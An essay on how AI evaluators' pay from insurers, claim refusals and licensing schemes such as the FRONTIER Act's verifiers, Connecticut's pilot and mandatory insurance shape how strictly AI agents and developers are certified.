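There is also little public evidence that AI test scores predict insurance losses. An article in Insurance Thought Leadership quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as saying that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". An agent's error rate can change with the questions, the tester and the version of the model. The article adds that when the evaluator is also the insurer, its test data are no longer independent.

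Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers have a financial reason to measure risk accurately. This is true of the risk they insure. But testing can make up for missing data on losses and still give the evaluator no reason to look for harm that never becomes a claim, such as wrongly refused refunds.

### Saving money by refusing claims

An insurer can reduce its losses by preventing harm or by refusing to pay for it. If the evaluator gets a fifth of the insurer's profit, it gains 20 cents from each dollar of avoided losses either way.

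A certificate can give the insurer grounds for refusal. Trout and colleagues write that falling out of compliance with a standard can serve as "a contractual hook for claims refusal". They compare this to cyber insurance, where a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can lead to a dispute over cover. (They are describing what standards can do in general, and do not say that AIUC's own policies work this way.)

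The Canadian city of Hamilton lost an insurance payout because of such a condition. Ransomware hit its computers in February 2024, and recovery had cost 18.3 million Canadian dollars by July 2025. The insurer refused the city's claim because the city had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (two-step logins). According to Global News (2025), the policy excluded losses if the lack of this protection was the root cause of the breach. An outside review found that the refusal was consistent with the policy, CP24 (2025) reports, so taxpayers will bear the full cost. The claim was for $5 million, according to CHCH, so insurance would not have covered most of the cost anyway.

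Hamilton's insurer had a reasonable argument, because the missing protection had contributed to the breach. A certification condition could be much broader. If the airline's agent had missed a quarterly test on offensive language, an insurer might use the lapse to refuse a claim about leaked passport numbers.

The evaluator would then have a conflict of interest, because it would gain by overlooking a fault before a loss and finding it afterward. Before a loss, it may lose a client by declaring that an agent no longer meets the standard. The same finding after a $1 million data leak with a $50,000 deductible could save the insurer $950,000 and the evaluator $190,000.

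Developers buy insurance partly to reassure customers, so few would keep paying AIUC if its insurers became known for refusing claims. The carrier, rather than the evaluator, may make the final decision on a claim, though it would probably rely on the evaluator's records. Trout and colleagues say insurers should pay valid claims promptly. But mortgage insurers also sold reassurance, and after the housing crash they cancelled cover on about a quarter of claims.

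If the insurer refuses to pay, the developer has to cover the loss itself. If the developer can't afford to, the airline and the passengers bear the loss. Either way, the insured loss is zero, so the evaluator keeps its commission, and an insurer that judges evaluators by their claims record may conclude that the evaluator is careful.

A milder penalty would preserve more of the link between harm and the evaluator's income. The memo on mandatory insurance recommends raising a rule-breaking company's premium or deductible instead of cancelling its cover. If a lapsed certificate raised the deductible from $50,000 to $200,000, the $1 million leak would still produce an insured loss of $800,000, and the evaluator would lose $160,000. The developer would also have a good reason to keep its certificate current.

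Harsh penalties can also make the tests less reliable. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, policyholders already resist giving insurers access to internal data because they worry that insurers might use it against them in a dispute. A developer that knows about a fault in its agent has less reason to tell the evaluator if the resulting report could later cause the developer to lose its insurance.

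## Rules that would strengthen the link

An evaluator and its carrier can change their contract without a new law. The earlier example combined a $100,000 fee, paid only if the agent passes, with a 15% base commission on a $200,000 premium and 20% of the underwriting profit. On those terms, the evaluator gains by passing any agent whose expected insured losses are below $790,000.

### Removing the reward for a pass

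Suppose the developer owes the fee whether or not its agent passes, as UL's clients did. Passing the agent then brings the evaluator only the insurance income, and its break-even loss falls to $290,000. Raising its profit share to 50% as well brings the figure down to $200,000. If the evaluator instead keeps its 20% share and gives up the base commission, the figure is $170,000, which is exactly where the carrier starts to lose money too. (The carrier's own break-even was $140,000 before, because the base commission took $30,000 of the premium.)

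| Fee | Base commission | Profit share | Evaluator's gain from a pass | Gain ends at expected losses of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on a pass | 15% | 20% | $158,000 − 0.2L | $790,000 |
| Only on a pass | 15% | 50% | $200,000 − 0.5L | $400,000 |
| Only on a pass | 15% | 100% | $270,000 − L | $270,000 |
| Owed either way | 15% | 20% | $58,000 − 0.2L | $290,000 |
| Owed either way | 15% | 50% | $100,000 − 0.5L | $200,000 |
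| Owed either way | None | 20% | $34,000 − 0.2L | $170,000 |

An evaluator that took all the profit and losses, but earned its fee only on a pass, would still gain from passing an agent until losses reached $270,000. If no fee or commission depended on the result, a 20% share of profit and losses would be enough to make it want to refuse the same agents the carrier would. Removing pay for volume therefore does more to protect certification standards than increasing the evaluator's share.

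A larger share still makes extra testing more worthwhile. The $50,000 month of red teaming has to prevent $250,000 of insured losses when the evaluator's share is 20%, but only $100,000 when it is 50%. A larger share also offsets rewards that no contract with the carrier can remove, such as the hope of keeping a client. In an earlier example, an evaluator expected to lose $48,000 of future profit by issuing a strict report. That expected loss would raise the $170,000 break-even to $410,000 with a 20% share, but only to $266,000 with a 50% share.

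Developers may resist paying for an evaluation they fail, particularly if a rival certifier charges only when they pass. An MGA also uses its base commission to pay staff. With 50 insured developers and expected losses of $60,000 each, giving up that commission would cut the evaluator's insurance income from $2.3 million a year to $1.1 million. The carrier would save $1.2 million a year and could pay it to the evaluator as a fixed annual fee. But if the two firms renegotiated the fee each year according to how many policies the evaluator had sold, the carrier would soon be paying for volume again.

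All these figures assume that the evaluator pays its share of a loss. If its profit commission can't fall below zero, it never loses money by passing a dangerous agent, even with a fixed fee and no base commission.

### Holding money back or asking for it back

To get around that floor, the carrier could hold each year's profit commission for five years, much as the NAIC's model law requires in some MGA contracts, and deduct the evaluator's share of later losses from the total held. With the same 50 developers and the original terms, the profit commission is $800,000 a year, so the carrier would eventually hold about $4 million. The evaluator would then bear a fifth of any unexpected loss up to about $20 million, but nothing beyond that, because the held commission would be used up.

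If an evaluator's investors want an 8% return and the deferred money earns 4%, deferring $4 million costs the evaluator $160,000 a year. The first five years would be harder for a new firm, which would have to pay its testers without receiving any profit commission. A law requiring deferral could therefore protect large evaluators from new competitors. The people who set a lax standard may also leave before the losses arrive and lose nothing themselves, unless the firm holds back part of their bonuses too.

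Alternatively, the carrier can pay at once and demand repayment when late claims arrive. This is easier on the evaluator's cash flow, but by then the evaluator may have spent the money, paid it out to shareholders or closed. If the carrier can expect to recover only half of what it is owed, the evaluator in effect bears ten cents of each dollar of late losses. If the fee is owed either way and the evaluator keeps its base commission, its break-even would rise from $290,000 to $580,000. A deposit or bank guarantee would fix this, but would cost about as much as deferring payment.

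Repayment also needs a rule for agents that have changed since the test. It would be unfair to charge the evaluator for a fault that the developer introduced six months later. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, lists changes that should prompt a bank to reassess a system, such as a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and altered instructions. A contract could use such a list to decide when the evaluator's responsibility for an old test ends. But developers change their agents constantly, so the evaluator could escape most late claims unless it also had to retest after each important change.

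### Publishing pass rates and losses

Buyers could better judge how strict a certification standard is if they knew what share of agents passed at the first attempt and how many attempts the others needed. They would learn little from an evaluator's final pass rate, because AIUC normally retests after repairs, and a strict evaluator with persistent clients might eventually pass almost everyone. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a bank's file on a high-risk system might include the test conditions, findings, repairs and retests, and certifiers could publish the same facts.

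Publishing first-attempt pass rates could also backfire. If one evaluator passes 80% of agents and another passes 50%, a careful airline may trust the second more, but a developer in a hurry will know to go to the first. The figures would raise standards only if enough buyers used them. They would also need to come with information about who applied, since the first evaluator may have had better applicants.

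A carrier could publish insured losses per million conversations for each evaluator's policies. This would help distinguish safer agents from riskier ones, which the loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes to pay claims) may not do because it measures how well the insurer set its prices. An agent with $100,000 of expected losses and a $200,000 premium has the same 50% loss ratio as an agent with $400,000 of expected losses and an $800,000 premium.

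Either figure is unreliable when it covers few policies. With 50 policies and $10 million in premiums, a single $1 million claim adds ten percentage points to the loss ratio, so several years may pass before a careless evaluator stands out. Insurers may also object that the figures would help rivals copy their prices. An insurer can improve its loss ratio by refusing claims, so it would also have to publish the number and value of the claims it refused.

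### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Legislators have mostly tried to control evaluators through licences. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers or systems. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom turned Dean Ball's version into model legislation, as Weil recounts.

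The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable.

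The developer chooses and pays both its annual auditor and its IVO. The auditor's payment may not depend on the result, which makes the fixed fee from the example a legal requirement. The auditor and developer also may not have a financial interest in each other. The bill has no equivalent clause for IVOs and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Department of Commerce.

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad report. It would also have to publish a redacted version within 30 days. But the bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO, and IVOs would have few potential clients. Suppose eight very large developers are split evenly among four IVOs, so that an IVO loses half its income if one client leaves. If it would certainly lose the client by writing a strict report,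 it can expect to earn more by being lenient, unless leniency raises its chance of losing its licence by more than 50 percentage points.

The courts would put almost no pressure on IVOs, because the bill makes them immune from suits over catastrophic losses, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A company that lost $2 billion could not sue an IVO even if the IVO had deliberately passed an unsafe developer. There is a case for some protection, since rating agencies refused to be named as experts when that meant heavier liability, and one AI catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator. But the immunity goes much further than a cap on damages would and removes the link between losses and income that AIUC is trying to create.

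Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, nevertheless describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability comes from the licence, which the government must revoke if models the IVO verified fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. The exception is sensible because it rewards an IVO for documenting the problems it finds.

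Weil objects that someone in government has to decide when an IVO has been too lenient. If public officials could reliably second-guess these technical judgements, there would be much less reason to hand the work to private firms. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees the division of labour as the bill's strength, because specialists do the assessing while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Yet the department still needs a good understanding of AI, because it must find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before granting a licence, and must withdraw the licence if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete.

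The bill offers some help, since expert panels would advise on licences and the department could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. Checking an assessment takes less expertise than carrying one out. If one IVO reports that a model's safeguards stop a certain attack and another IVO gets past them, an official can ask for a demonstration.

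Officials would find it harder to challenge a judgement call, because the bill defines acceptable risk as risk that a model's expected benefits outweigh. An IVO could defend a doubtful pass by pointing to large benefits. So licensing looks like a workable check on false or lazy reports, but a much weaker one on an IVO that keeps resolving its doubts in the client's favour.

The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it was still in committee that September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add rules on containing models.

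### Connecticut's pilot and California's failed shield

Connecticut has already passed a law that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot programme and requires a policy institute to evaluate the results and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, reports that the pilot begins on July 1, 2027, and Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that it lasts four years.

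Fathom describes the scheme as voluntary, with verifiers testing products against safety standards that the state sets. Weil expects developers to choose and pay their verifiers here too. A certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

In a pilot with five verifiers, the state could assign some companies to verifiers at random, let others choose, and have a second verifier repeat a sample of tests from both groups. If the chosen verifiers missed more faults than the assigned ones, legislators elsewhere would have direct evidence about AI and wouldn't have to rely on evidence from factories and bonds. But a voluntary scheme may attract too few companies for this comparison, and the weakest developers are the least likely to join.

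California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by private bodies, which the state attorney general would have accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session, but Weil expects similar proposals to return. He argues that developers with this protection do only what is required to get it, whereas liability would push them to look for any cheap way to reduce risk.

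A shield would also weaken the effect of loss-linked revenue. In the earlier example, 12 cents of each dollar of harm became insured loss and the evaluator lost 2.4 cents. If a shield defeated three quarters of the claims, the evaluator would lose 0.6 cents, while developers would be willing to pay more for its certificate. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, an earlier version of the state's law also contained a safe harbour that gave AI users some protection under state privacy and unfair trade laws.

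### Putting the insurer in the verifier's place

Weil would keep the licensed verifiers but make them insurers. Developers of the most advanced models would have to carry liability insurance, and the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent and behaved properly. Insurers would do the testing themselves or hire an independent firm, which would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Developers would get no immunity. Weil thinks Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act.

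Compulsory cover would close one large gap in the present arrangement, which is that only half of certified developers have a policy. The evaluator's break-even would fall from $1.29 million to $790,000 without any change to its contract. The insurer would also hire the evaluator, although the developer would still choose the insurer.

The plan needs insurers willing to sell the cover, but many are pulling back from insuring AI, and even the largest specialist policies would pay only a small fraction of what a leading developer could owe. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell, set high where there is little evidence. They insured satellites before any had been lost, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. He thinks the system is working if a developer can't afford the premium for what it wants to do.

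That reply is persuasive when insurers charge a high price, but less so when they refuse to offer cover at all. A few willing insurers could then decide which companies may build advanced AI. Legislators under pressure to keep the industry going might lower the minimum cover or accept financially weaker insurers, which could promise more than they can pay, as the mortgage insurers did.

Weil insists on adequate capital, which complicates his claim that the government could supervise insurers without understanding AI. To know how much capital is adequate, a regulator has to estimate how many insured developers could suffer losses at once and how large those losses could be. Setting the minimum cover raises the same difficulty. His plan would still need some public expertise, though probably less than licensing does, because insurers would do the detailed testing.

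A smaller step would be to require insurance only from the government's own suppliers at first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public buyers require frontier AI companies to have explicit cover for AI risks, and that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for AI exclusions. Developers could decline such contracts, so none would be forced out of business if insurers refused to quote.

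### Losses too large to insure

Premiums barely reflect extreme and unlikely disasters, so Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Targeted public oversight would cover the risks that premiums leave out. Disclosure would let outsiders challenge a careless estimate. Liability for false assessments is a weaker tool because it wouldn't cover an estimate that is honest but badly researched.

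He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do. If a disaster left $30 billion unpaid and six developers split it equally, each would owe $5 billion. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, as nuclear operators began to do after Three Mile Island. But a developer that could pay the whole bill itself would have less reason to be careful if its rivals paid most of it.

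Public cover is another option. After the September 11 attacks, Congress agreed to share the cost of extreme losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year. A similar scheme for AI would help victims, but it would not help maintain certification standards unless insurers and evaluators also lost money when the government paid.

Weil's most unusual suggestion is to award punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that can be proved in court. If courts awarded $500 million for a near miss, the practice would cost the developer an average of $5 million a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The penalty would come while the catastrophe could still be prevented. However, judges would have to estimate both probabilities, and a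 tenfold error in either would change the award tenfold. Even if insurance covered such damages, a policy with a $50 million limit would pay only a tenth of the award, and the evaluator would bear only a share of that payment.

### Can an evaluator with a stake be independent?

Brundage and colleagues instead try to free auditors from commercial influence. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" like the US board that supervises accounting firms. Its 48 authors include Weil, Ball, and Trout and Dattani of AIUC, though not all of them endorse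 every claim.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What a careless evaluator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Its licence, with immunity from most lawsuits |
| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five approved verifiers | The developer | Probably its place in the pilot |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | The developer, from accredited bodies | The developer | Probably its accreditation |
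| Weil's mandatory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | Claims, if the insurer does the testing, or the insurer's business |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard terms limit the developer's choice | Still open | Its accreditation |

Loss-linked revenue can conflict with rules like these. An evaluator that shares an insurer's profit earns more when the insurer refuses a claim or when a developer's records are too thin to prove a fault. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that discovers its earlier approval is no longer valid must report this within seven days. If the IVO also earned a profit commission, that report could reduce its own income by helping victims win claims.

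The Act's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer might exclude an evaluator like AIUC from the annual audits. The carrier pays AIUC's profit commission, but the amount depends on the developer's insurance claims, and the bill doesn't define a financial interest. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that functionally independent people should review high-risk AI. It is easier to separate testers from the people who build and run a system than to remove the testers' financial interest in how it performs.

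A flat fee from the developer avoids the conflict over claims but leaves the evaluator worried about losing its client. Disclosing the profit commission would alert buyers to it without changing the incentive. A cleaner arrangement would have the carrier bear the losses and pay a flat fee to an outside evaluator that has no part in handling claims. The evaluator would then work for a client that wants accurate information about insured risks, and it would gain nothing by hiding a fault after a loss.

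The evaluator's report could state how thorough the evaluation was. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which depend partly on how much confidential information auditors see and how much they must rely on the company's word. Auditors at the lowest level can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. If the certificate recorded how long the auditors tested the system and what access they had, a buyer could at least tell a month of attacks with full access from three days of attacks without it.

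But an evaluator on a flat fee has no financial reason to look beyond the tests in its contract, so the carrier would have to pay for some open-ended searching and have another team repeat part of the work. For harms that would never lead to a claim, such as the airline agent's wrongly refused refunds, someone else would have to pay for the search.
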